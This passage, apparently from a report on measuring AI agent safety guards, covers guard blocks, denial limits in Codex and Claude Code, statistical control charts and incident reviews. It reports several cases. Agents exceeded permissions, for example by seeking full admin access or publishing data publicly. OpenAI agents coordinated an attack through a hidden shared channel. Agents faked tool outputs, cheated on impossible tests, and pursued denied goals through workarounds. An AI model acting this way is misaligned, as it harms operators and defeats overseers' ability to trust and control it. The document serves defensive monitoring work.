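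A team also has to decide whether to count individual blocks or episodes, where an episode includes all the blocks from one problem. Suppose the agent attempts a deletion, retries it twice and then asks a person, and the guard blocks all three attempts. Counting by block records two retries and one request to a person, although the episode ended with the request. Episodes are better for describing how the agent resolves a refusal, and the number of blocks per episode shows how many attempts that takes.

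It also matters whether the block was correct, because repeating a harmless call after a false alarm is different from repeating a harmful call after a correct block. If the team reviews a sample of blocks, it should record the outcomes for correct blocks and false alarms separately.

#### Recovery and unfinished work

In two of Wu and colleagues' cases, the guard's explanation led to a safe result. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool that would also have overwritten a source file. After the guard blocked the tool, the agent copied the files itself. In the other, a database update command would also have deleted three tables. After the block, the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

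Explaining the problem without stopping the action worked less well. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that lets a command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent reversed some changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Under YoloFS, 22.5% of the tasks finished safely, compared with 60.8% under Caper.

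Blocks can also leave legitimate work unfinished. On a separate set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Agents declined or paused for the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. By subtraction, about 26% of tasks ended with none of these results, compared with 14% without the guard. The guard therefore replaced some of the harm with tasks that never reached a clear end, which an indicator based only on blocks and harm would not show.

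OpenAI has published figures on recovery in actual use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions to illustrate the company's internal use of Codex.

| Step | Number |
|---|---:|
| Actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Continued by a safer route after denial | 4 |
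| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer approved about 99% of the actions it examined and denied about 1%, or 0.07% of all actions. Neither denial rate is comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two products send different actions to review. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on how a company configures the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial harmful actions, which helps show whether its high approval rate reflects leniency. It refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of those prompted by three kinds of planted instruction. The 99.3% figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, though they considered many of the additional misses minor.

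The approval measurements come from requests that users had themselves approved. A denial in that sample might be a false alarm, or the user might have approved something dangerous, as most of the 1,053 testers did. Users' approvals are therefore a poor standard for judging the guard's decisions.

After a denial, Codex found an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. This is encouraging because each recovery avoids an interruption, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged which solutions were acceptable. If the new action stays inside the sandbox, the reviewer never examines it. A team that reports a recovery rate should check a sample of the recoveries, or it may count cases where the agent pursued the denied goal another way as successes.

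The recovery rate also depends on what the software tells the agent. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent should continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise stop and ask. Claude Code gives similar instructions. Rewriting these instructions could make the agent ask for help more often even if the underlying model stayed the same, so the log should record the version of the denial message along with the guard's policy.

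### Limits on repeated denials

Both products also stop an agent that accumulates too many denials.

| Product | Consecutive denials | Other limit | What happens |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn | The software interrupts the turn |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in one session | The software returns to manual approval |

In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so the other limit catches agents whose denied requests are mixed with approved ones. When Claude Code runs without a user present, nobody can approve actions, so Anthropic says the process ends instead.

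These limits reduce the number of blocks in the log. Suppose June's 150 blocks had come from 99 sessions with one block each and one session with 51 in a row. A limit of three consecutive denials would have ended the long run after its third block and cut the monthly total by 32%, to 102, even though the agent's tendency to get stuck was the same. After introducing a limit, a team should report how many sessions reach it, because the number of blocks in those sessions no longer shows how long the agent would have continued.

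In Claude Code, reaching the limit also moves later decisions to a person, so further refusals in that session are human rejections, not guard blocks. A chart of guard blocks would make the problem appear to end when a person had to take over.

An agent is less likely to reach a limit on consecutive denials by chance than a limit on total denials. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the invented June rate of 2.4%, the guard would deny three harmless calls in a row only about once in 70,000 times. Three consecutive denials therefore suggest that something is wrong, though the cause may be a harmless command that the agent keeps retrying and the guard keeps refusing. At the same rate, 20 false alarms would accumulate after about 830 harmless guarded calls, so a long session could reach Claude Code's limit on total denials even if the agent did nothing wrong.

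## Telling a real change from noise or a change in workload

The guard on the invented operations agent blocked 150 of 5,000 guarded calls in June and 75 of 5,000 in July. The agent may have attempted fewer harmful actions, or somebody may have loosened the guard. Monthly figures also vary when neither has changed, because different tickets arrive each month. The team should check whether chance or a different workload could explain the fall before it looks for a cause in the agent or the guard.

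### How uncertain a small count is

In June, operators revoked six of the 110 capabilities activated that month, or 5.5%. Six revocations would also be an unsurprising result if the true long-run rate were 4% or 8%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For a share $\hat p$ among $n$ items, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

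where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 6/110$, it runs from 2.5% to 11.4%.

A simpler and more common formula is $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. NIST's *Confidence intervals* points out that its lower limit can be negative, which is impossible for a share. With one revocation among 110 capabilities, the interval would run from −0.9% to 2.7%. The Wilson interval can't go below zero, and it works well for nearly all sample sizes and rates.

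June's margin is about 4.5 percentage points, which puts the top of the interval at more than four times the bottom. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for judging the margin relative to the size of the rate. By that standard, June's data gives a very imprecise estimate of the revocation rate. If July had 12 revocations among 110 capabilities, the share would have doubled, but a difference that large would arise by chance well over one time in ten if both months had the same underlying rate.

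### When the count is zero

The true rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The upper 95% limit for the rate after zero events is therefore roughly $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. If operators had revoked none of June's 110 new capabilities, the limit would have been 2.7%.

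The rule also works for capability-days. The agent's older capabilities had no revocations in about 8,600 capability-days, so the upper limit for their rate is 0.35 per 1,000. The new capabilities had six revocations in about 1,500 capability-days, a rate of 4 per 1,000. If every capability had the same daily risk, the chance that all six revocations would fall on the new ones would be $(1{,}500/10{,}100)^6$, or about one in 90,000. But this assumes that the six revocations had separate causes. If one faulty credential caused all six, the chance would be $1{,}500/10{,}100$, or about one in seven, and the difference between old and new capabilities could easily be luck.

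Limits like these cover only sampling error. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, reports that a guard he developed raised no false alarms in four sets of 10,000 harmless messages. The upper Wilson limit for each set is 0.038%. The rule of three gives 0.03% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Metere generated the messages from templates, so the limit applies to messages like those, not to what a company's users might write.

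### A control chart for the block rate

A control chart plots an indicator over time, with a center line at its usual level and a limit on either side. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that the limits should contain almost all points as long as the process is stable. Most charts place them three standard deviations from the center. For a block rate with center $\bar p$ and $n$ guarded calls per point, they are

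$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

With 3% of 5,000 guarded calls blocked, the limits are about 2.3% and 3.7%, or 114 and 186 blocks. July's 1.5% is more than six standard deviations below the center. Allowing for the uncertainty in June's 3% reduces the difference to about five standard deviations. If the calls are independent, July's fall is a real change.

The chart doesn't show what caused a signal. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* makes the general point that even when a signal is correct, someone still has to find out what changed.

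One month is a short baseline. A team would normally set the center line from a longer stable period and then keep it fixed. *Introducing qicharts2*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts in healthcare, recommends keeping the baseline fixed because shifts then show up faster than when the analyst recalculates the limits with every new point.

Plotting more often gives earlier warning, but each point is based on less data. On a daily chart, with about 167 guarded calls per point, the limits would be 0% and 7%, so even a day with no blocks would not count as a signal. The team could still notice the July change from a long run of days below the center line.

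### Blocks that cluster in a few sessions

The formula gives limits that are too narrow, because it is accurate only if each of the 5,000 guarded calls is blocked or allowed independently of the others. An agent may retry a call that has just been blocked, so blocks tend to come in groups, and one stuck session can move the monthly rate a long way.

One remedy is to resample whole sessions, a form of bootstrapping. The team lists June's 4,000 sessions, each with its numbers of blocks and guarded calls. Software draws 4,000 sessions at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their block rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting rates replaces the one in the formula. Because each session stays whole, related blocks within it enter or leave the sample together. Chalef and colleagues handled repeated trials in one of their benchmarks this way, keeping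 all trials of a task together across 100,000 draws.

The result depends on how June's 150 blocks were spread across sessions. If 50 sessions had one block each and 50 had two, the limits would widen only to about 2.1% and 3.9%, and July's 1.5% would still be a real change. If 99 sessions had one block each and one stuck session had 51, the limits would be about 0% and 6%, and July's rate would be well inside them. In that case, the team should look at the stuck session first. Without it, June's rate would have been 2.0%, so most of July's apparent improvement would come from the absence of that one session.

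Confidence intervals need a similar correction. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, replaces $n$ in the Wilson interval with an effective sample size, $n^*$. June's 5,000 guarded calls are equivalent to about 3,000 independent calls with the first spread of blocks and fewer than 300 with the second.

A team with a longer history can instead measure how much the rate normally varies between periods. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which saw about 95% of patients within four hours. With roughly 280,000 patients a week, the standard limits were only about 0.12 percentage points from the average, while the weekly figures ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%. Most weeks fell outside those limits, even though a chart based on the usual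 week-to-week variation showed nothing unusual. Laney's P′ chart multiplies the width of the standard limits by a factor estimated from the differences between successive points.

The P′ chart also allows for variation that affects many sessions at once, such as a busy week of refunds. Resampling June's sessions can miss this variation. However, the chart treats it as normal, so if the mix of tickets varies a lot from week to week, the limits may become too wide to reveal a change in the agent.

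### A change in the mix of work

Suppose the guard blocks 1% of guarded calls in tasks that only require reading data and 5% in tasks that require changing it. In June, the two kinds of task produce equal numbers of guarded calls, so the overall block rate is 3%. If read-only tasks later account for three quarters of the guarded calls, the overall rate falls to 2%, although neither the agent nor the guard has changed. Breaking the calls down by type of task shows that the workload shifted while the block rate for each type stayed the same.

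| Invented data | June | New mix | New mix, higher rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read-only tasks | 25 of 2,500 (1%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Writing tasks | 125 of 2,500 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| All tasks | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |
| Rate at June's mix | 3% | 3% | 3.6% |

In the last column, the guard blocks a larger share of calls in both kinds of task, yet the overall rate is still lower than in June. The bottom row removes the effect of the mix. If $w_k$ is the share of June's guarded calls that came from task type $k$, and $r_k$ is that type's block rate in a later month, the adjusted rate is

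$$\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

A larger shift toward read-only tasks could explain all of July's fall. If seven eighths of July's guarded calls had come from read-only tasks, the same two rates would have produced exactly 75 blocks.

The team should sort tasks by what the ticket asks for, not by what the agent did. If a task counts as "writing" whenever the agent tries to change something, an agent that starts making unnecessary changes will move tasks into that category, and its worse behavior will look like a change in workload.

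Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Introducing qicharts2*, a chart of urinary infections combined across six hospitals shows no sign of a change, but separate charts show shifts at two of them. Small changes in the same direction may be visible only in the total, so it makes sense to plot both the total and its parts.

A faster pace of work can also raise the number of flags. In one of Metere's tests, a monitor flagged any sender that made 60 or more requests a minute. The test software sent about 250 messages a second, so the monitor flagged 94% of the harmless messages. Metere considers this correct behavior under an unrealistic load, but a company that moved its overnight tickets into one fast batch could see a similar jump in flags.

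### Marking changes and replaying calls

Every chart should have a dated marker for each change of model, prompt, policy or guard. Without markers, someone reading a chart months later has to reconstruct what changed, and may settle on the first plausible explanation. Changes to tool descriptions, denial messages and default approval modes need markers too, because they can affect the counts.

After a lasting change, the old center line may no longer be useful. *Introducing qicharts2* allows an analyst to start a new one if the shift is sustained, has a known cause, goes in the desired direction and is expected to continue. It advises against software that does this automatically at every shift. The condition about direction is hard to apply to guard blocks, because fewer blocks can be good or bad. A team should find out which before it accepts 1.5% as the new center line.

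Some changes will have no marker because nobody on the team made them. Chalef and colleagues ran agents with and without skills at the same time because the behavior of models offered over the internet can change between runs. A company comparing two versions of its agent should also run them at the same time.

A marker also doesn't help much when two changes happen together. If the company replaced both the model and the guard on 1 July, the team could run the old and new guards on the same recorded calls, without executing them. The new guard should block fewer of these calls than the old one if the guard change caused July's fall in blocks, and about as many if the model change did.

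| Calls | Guard | Block rate if the agent attempts less | Block rate if the guard is looser |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June's | June's | 3% | 3% |
| June's | July's | 3% | 1.5% |
| July's | June's | 1.5% | 3% |
| July's | July's | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The second and third rows distinguish the cases. But a workload shift would give the same results as a less harmful agent, so the team still needs the breakdown by task.

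Because both guards examine identical calls, the team can compare them with McNemar's test, as Metere did with his systems. Let $b$ be the number of calls that only the old guard blocks and $c$ the number that only the new one blocks. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time if the guards had the same block rate. If July's guard blocked 75 of June's 150 blocked calls and nothing else, $b$ would be 75, $c$ would be 0 and the statistic would be 73.

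The calls on which the guards disagree are also the ones worth reviewing, even if the test finds no difference in the rates. With the invented figures for a looser guard, 15 of those 75 calls would be harmful ones that July's guard let through, and the other 60 would be false alarms that it avoided. If $b$ and $c$ were both 40, the rates would be equal, but the new guard would have changed 80 decisions.

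Replaying logged calls through a new guard works only if the log contains everything the old guard had when it decided, including the user's instructions and any relevant history. A guard built on a language model may answer differently each time, so the team should first check how often the old guard reproduces its own logged decisions. Replay also can't show how the agent would have reacted to different decisions. If the new guard allows a call that the old one blocked, the retries logged after that block would never have happened.

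### Alert thresholds and many charts

The three-standard-deviation rule is a convention. On a stable chart with normally distributed data, a point falls outside the limits by chance 0.27% of the time. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, from the same textbook as *Introducing qicharts2*, gives this as one false alarm in about 370 points. A chart with one point per month would therefore produce a false alarm about once every 31 years.

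A team with many charts will get false alarms much more often. If it tracks six indicators for each of ten task types and checks them weekly, it has 60 charts and can expect a false alarm about every six weeks. With limits at two standard deviations, it would get almost three a week, and people would probably start to ignore them.

Researchers have the same problem when they make many comparisons. On one benchmark, Chalef and colleagues tested whether skills helped agents at eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. Taken separately, all eight 95% intervals showed an improvement. After Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons, only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

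Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. For 60 charts, limits at about 3.3 standard deviations would keep the chance of any false alarm in a given week near 5%. Most teams would do better to set alerts on a few overall indicators and use the other charts to investigate. The right threshold depends on how much effort an unnecessary investigation takes compared with the harm a missed change could do. A team might accept frequent false alarms about attempts to send customer data outside the company, but not about blocked reads of order statuses.

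When real changes are rare, most alerts can be false, as with scanners for rare malicious skills. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* describes a simulation of 2,000 charts, half with a real shift. Two rules based on runs of points above or below the center line signaled on 885 of the 1,000 shifted charts and 73 of the 1,000 stable ones. At the same rates, if only one chart in 20 had shifted, about 39% of the signals would be correct.

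### Rare, severe events

A team should investigate a severe event without waiting for the count to cross a control limit. In a NIST example, a count averages 0.8 per period and the upper limit is 3.48, so the chart signals only when a period has at least four events. If an agent leaked customer records 0.8 times a month on average, three leaks in one month would count as normal variation. The limit shows only whether the rate has changed, and for leaks the usual rate may already be unacceptable.

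The team should agree in advance which events, such as a leak of personal data or the deletion of records with no backup, will trigger a review the first time they happen. One event is too little data to estimate a rate, but its log entries may be enough to find the fault that caused it.

Charts can still help show whether such events are becoming less common, but this takes longer. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends plotting the number of opportunities between events. In its example, there were 16 cases of oxygen deprivation among 2,193 births, and the chart would signal an improvement only after 518 births in a row without a case, about four times the average gap. If the operations agent caused one severe event per 4,000 sessions, or about one a month, the team would need roughly four months without one before the chart signaled an improvement.

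## Checking the indicators against what happened

Anthropic lists three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down many processes at once and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control.

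A company can compile a list like this from its block records, but not a list of the calls the guard should have blocked but didn't, because the log records these misses as allowed calls, just like thousands of harmless ones. The invented June data included ten misses among 4,850 allowed calls, which assumes that somebody had examined every call. In practice, the team has to search the allowed calls for misses.

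### Reviewing a sample of allowed calls

Suppose an analyst reviews 500 of June's allowed calls, chosen at random. On average, the sample will contain

$$500 \times \frac{10}{4{,}850} \approx 1$$

miss, and there is about one chance in three that it will contain none. Finding none wouldn't show that the guard had caught everything. By the rule of three, up to 3/500 of the allowed calls, or about 29, could still be misses.

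A sample of 500 calls may not show why blocks fell in July either. July's 4,925 allowed calls included five misses if the agent attempted less harm, or 25 if somebody loosened the guard. Finding no misses in the sample would favor the first explanation, because the chance of that is 59% under the first and 7% under the second. But finding one miss would do little to distinguish them, because the chances are 33% and 19%.

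The analyst's mistakes can also outnumber the real misses. If she wrongly judged 1% of the harmless calls to be harmful, she would report about five false misses along with the one real miss. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. Both reviewers need the ticket, the user's instructions and the earlier steps in the session, because a deletion can look routine without them.

### Sampling risky calls more heavily

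Misses are easier to find where harmful calls are more common. Suppose the team splits June's allowed calls into risky ones, such as deletions and exports, and routine ones, but still reviews 500 in total.

| Invented June data | Allowed calls | Misses | Calls reviewed | Misses expected in the review | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky | 450 | 8 | 300 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Routine | 4,400 | 2 | 200 | 0.1 | 22 |

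The review should now find about five misses instead of one, which gives engineers more examples to learn from. To estimate the total, the team has to correct for the uneven sampling. If group $h$ has $N_h$ allowed calls, of which the analyst reviews $n_h$ and finds $m_h$ misses, the estimate is

$$\hat M = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h.$$

Five misses among the risky calls and none among the routine ones give an estimate of $1.5 \times 5 = 7.5$ misses. Without the weights, the team would take five in 500 as a rate of 1% and estimate about 49.

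The standard error of the estimate for risky calls, its typical distance from the true number, falls from about eight misses to two. The estimate for routine calls remains imprecise. Finding no misses among 200 of them still leaves up to 66 plausible in total, and finding a single one would add 22 to the estimate.

Reviewing every risky call would leave too few routine calls in the sample and make the estimated total less reliable. If the analyst reviewed all 450 risky calls and only 50 routine ones, she would find all eight risky misses, but each routine miss she found would count as 88. The standard error of the total would be about 13, compared with nine for the plain random sample and seven for the split in the table.

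The team should sort calls by features such as the tool, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effect is reversible. The guard's risk score isn't enough, because the guard usually scores the calls it misses as safe.

### Planted calls and outside records

The team can also test the guard by planting calls that look harmful but would do no damage if allowed, such as deleting made-up orders from a copy of the database. The daily test call only shows that the guard is connected. To measure how much the guard misses, the team should plant calls that vary in kind and difficulty, and keep their labels where the guard can't read them.

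Suppose the guard stops 75 of 100 planted calls. The 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate is 66% to 82%. If a review of June's blocks also confirms that 30 were correct, and the guard catches real harmful calls at the same rate $s$, the number of misses is about

$$30 \times \frac{1-s}{s} = 30 \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 10.$$

The interval for the catch rate implies about six to 16 misses, a much narrower range than the zero to 29 implied by a random sample that contains no misses. However, the narrower range is valid only if the planted calls are as hard to catch as the real ones. Auto mode missed 7% of Apollo Research's attacks and 81% of the unauthorized actions in Ji and colleagues' test. With 30 correct blocks, the first rate would imply two misses and the second 128. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

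Records in the target systems provide evidence that doesn't depend on the guard or on planted calls. To find a harmful call that the guard missed, the analyst has to look for signs that somebody later undid its effect, such as restored orders, reversed refunds or customer complaints, and trace each one back to the call. Checking that every change has a matching approval won't find these calls, because the guard allowed them. Tracing reversals and complaints reveals only visible harm, so it will miss an agent that read data it shouldn't have.

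When two methods find some of the same misses, the overlap helps estimate how many both overlooked. Suppose the sample review finds five misses and the list of restored orders reveals four, of which two are in both sets. The review found half of the misses on the other list, so if the methods are independent, its five are probably about half of the total:

$$\frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 10.$$

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. With so few misses, the estimate is rough, and it will be too low if both methods tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

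### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

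Serious harm meant a score of 7 or above, but the gap held at every severity level tested. The comparison is more relevant to safety than a count of blocks because it covers harmful actions that went ahead. It doesn't show that switching to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half, though.

The first problem is that both percentages use flagged sessions as the denominator, so they depend on how often the safety systems raise a flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally harmful. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions because those sessions run longer, for example.

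Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or explain what triggers a flag, so readers can't check how much of the gap could be chance. If each mode had 100 flagged sessions, a gap of six to two could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each mode, a gap of 63 to 24 would be strong evidence of a real difference.

The users and their work may also differ between modes. People who work on production systems may keep manual approval because their mistakes are more serious. Suppose that, in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems contained serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. Both published figures would follow if production work made up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions. Session length could have the opposite effect, because a longer auto mode session has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

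The grades are also uncertain because a model assigned them. If it wrongly marked 2% of sessions in both modes as seriously harmful, the relative gap would look smaller than it was. An error rate that differed between modes could create a gap. For instance, the model had to determine whether approving a prompt counted as asking for the action, which comes up mainly under manual approval. The article doesn't describe any human check of the grades.

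The planted-command study of 1,053 testers has none of these three weaknesses, and its results also favored auto mode. The direction of the difference is therefore more credible than its size. A better test would make auto mode the default for randomly chosen users at different times and compare harm across all their sessions. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans the following week. Staggering a change like this would allow that comparison.

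### Tracing incidents back

When the team finds a serious error, it can use that error to test the indicators. For example, if the operations agent deletes live orders, an analyst can follow the linked records from the deletion back to the original request for the connector, then check what each indicator showed before the deletion.

| What the analyst finds | Weakness in the measurements |
|---|---|
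| An indicator crossed its limit, but nobody acted | The alert didn't reach the right person or seemed unimportant |
| An indicator changed but stayed within its limits | The threshold was too wide, or the total hid the change |
| The log contained the warning signs, but no indicator counted them | An indicator is missing |
| The warning signs weren't in the log | The log is incomplete |

Warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known, so the analyst should also look at periods without incidents. Suppose guard blocks rose sharply before three of four incidents, but also in 12 of 40 ordinary weeks. Only three of the 15 rises, or 20%, preceded an incident. The indicator would be useful for deciding where to look, but most of its alerts would be false.

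METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends a broader investigation to establish which models were involved, what conditions they operated under and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation should also examine whether training caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

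### What incident reports leave out

Companies can also learn from other organizations' incidents, but published reports often lack the facts needed to compare them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 incidents in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the limits its operator had set. All were public by late September 2026.

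Bouke separates the chance of an out-of-scope effect on attempt $t$ into two parts:

$$e_t = a_t b_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and $b_t$ is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. To estimate them separately, an analyst needs both successful and blocked attempts. The incident reports give neither the number of attempts before the successful one nor the number that the environment blocked. They have the reverse of the guard log's problem, because they describe the misses and leave out the blocks.

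Counting only completed actions can considerably understate how often an agent attempts prohibited ones. In one evaluation that recorded both, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but completed one in only three (12%). Only 23 of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke also reviewed distinguished, even partly, between blocked and successful attempts.

Nine of the 22 incident reports don't show whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. In six other incidents, the task was impossible within those limits. An overly strict gate could put the operations agent in the same position by blocking access that a ticket requires.

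Five reports don't record whether the agent stopped or kept going. Even when a report records that an agent continued, the agent may not have chosen to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only completed stops would not distinguish this agent from one that never tried to stop.

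Most of the incidents that occurred during evaluations have no recorded detection date. In one that does, involving an Australian statistics portal, the developer detected the event 54 days after it happened and disclosed it 44 days after that.

Bouke recommends that incident reports include at least:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
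- what allowed the action to take effect, such as open internet access or an exposed credential
- how many agents took part and how they shared information
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure

The counts of omissions are uncertain. A second reader, who couldn't see the first reader's answers, gave the same answer on whether the task was feasible in only 55% of cases. Agreement was higher for stopping (77%) and coordination (86%). Bouke also chose the questions to fit his own model. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, and 20 produced an effect outside the agent's limits, so the collection can't show how often production agents cause harm or how often controls succeed.

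### Coordination outside the indicators

Seven of the incidents in Bouke's review involved several agents, and in all seven the agents improvised a shared channel that their environment wasn't meant to provide. In the best-known example, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, which they had set up in an internal software cache.

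Indicators calculated separately for each agent could easily miss this kind of coordination. One agent's log might show only that it saved a file to the cache, and another's only that it read one. Both actions could be permitted, and no agent would need to request a new capability. To find such channels, a team can list every place that several agents can both read and write, then count how often one agent reads something another wrote.

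Some agents also produced false tool outputs in their own transcripts, which is another reason to compare logs with records that agents can't edit. The investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their findings don't show which indicator would have given the earliest warning.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a manager rewards the operations team for reducing June's 3% block rate to 2%. The team could do this by improving the agent, or by sending another 2,500 harmless reads through the guard. If the guard allowed all those reads, the rate would be 150/7,500, or 2%, but the agent would be no safer.

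Vendors have similar incentives. A vendor that advertises how many actions its guard stops can raise that number by blocking more harmless calls. If customers judge the guard by a fixed set of planted calls, the vendor can tune it to those calls. The team should keep some planted calls secret, as Apollo Research did when it withheld attacks from Anthropic, and replace them regularly.

Using blocks to train the agent creates a more serious problem. If training penalizes every block, the agent may learn to avoid harmful actions, but it may also learn to take them in ways the guard doesn't detect. For example, if a rule stops only bulk deletions, the agent could delete 40 unverified orders one at a time without penalty. Training could also reinforce routes the guard never checks, like the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test.

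After such training, a low block rate is weak evidence of safety because the training selected for it directly. The team needs evidence that was not used in the training, such as reviews of allowed calls and records from the target systems.

ImpossibleBench, one of the benchmarks in Bouke's review, gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. Rewarding an agent for justified stops as well as completed tasks might therefore reduce its incentive to find a way around the guard. But if the reward for stopping is too large, the agent may stop when it could have done the work safely.

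### California's disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars are a useful precedent because companies reported a similar count of interventions for more than a decade. From 2014, companies testing on public roads had to report their "disengagements" every year. The former rule, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, covered cases when the autonomous mode switched off after a technical failure, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies also reported the miles they drove, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

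A self-driving car's disengagement resembles a guard block because both stop an automated system before any harm is certain. The disengagement counts left out much of the activity that could have produced disengagements. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports excluded simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and vehicles operating under deployment permits.

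#### Why companies were hard to compare

The department intended the definition to keep companies from "reporting each common or routine disengagement", according to a passage quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. But 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* says that each company developed its own idea of what it had to report. So a company with few miles between disengagements might have poor technology, or it might report every small issue.

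The driving conditions differed too. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that in a sufficiently complex environment, even an attentive person would find it nearly impossible to avoid taking the wheel. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he says that drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, and that the metric led companies to test in easier places. Fenwick, a law firm, gives the example in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* of a company that tests faulty new software in California while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona.

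Even one company's trend could be hard to interpret. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* says Cruise reported the two halves of 2019 separately because upgrades and new testing procedures had drastically reduced its disengagement rate. Since both changes affected the rate, it couldn't show on its own how much the technology had improved.

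The department said it didn't intend the reports for comparing companies, but people used them that way. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first with 29,945 miles between disengagements and Cruise second with 28,520. The 5% difference is too small to mean much when definitions and routes vary.

Waymo also changed its view of the metric. In a 2019 blog post, it publicized a 50% fall in its disengagement rate, to one every 11,017 miles, and said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. A year later, according to Claims Journal (2020), the company said the metric didn't provide relevant insights into its technology.

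#### The case for the reports

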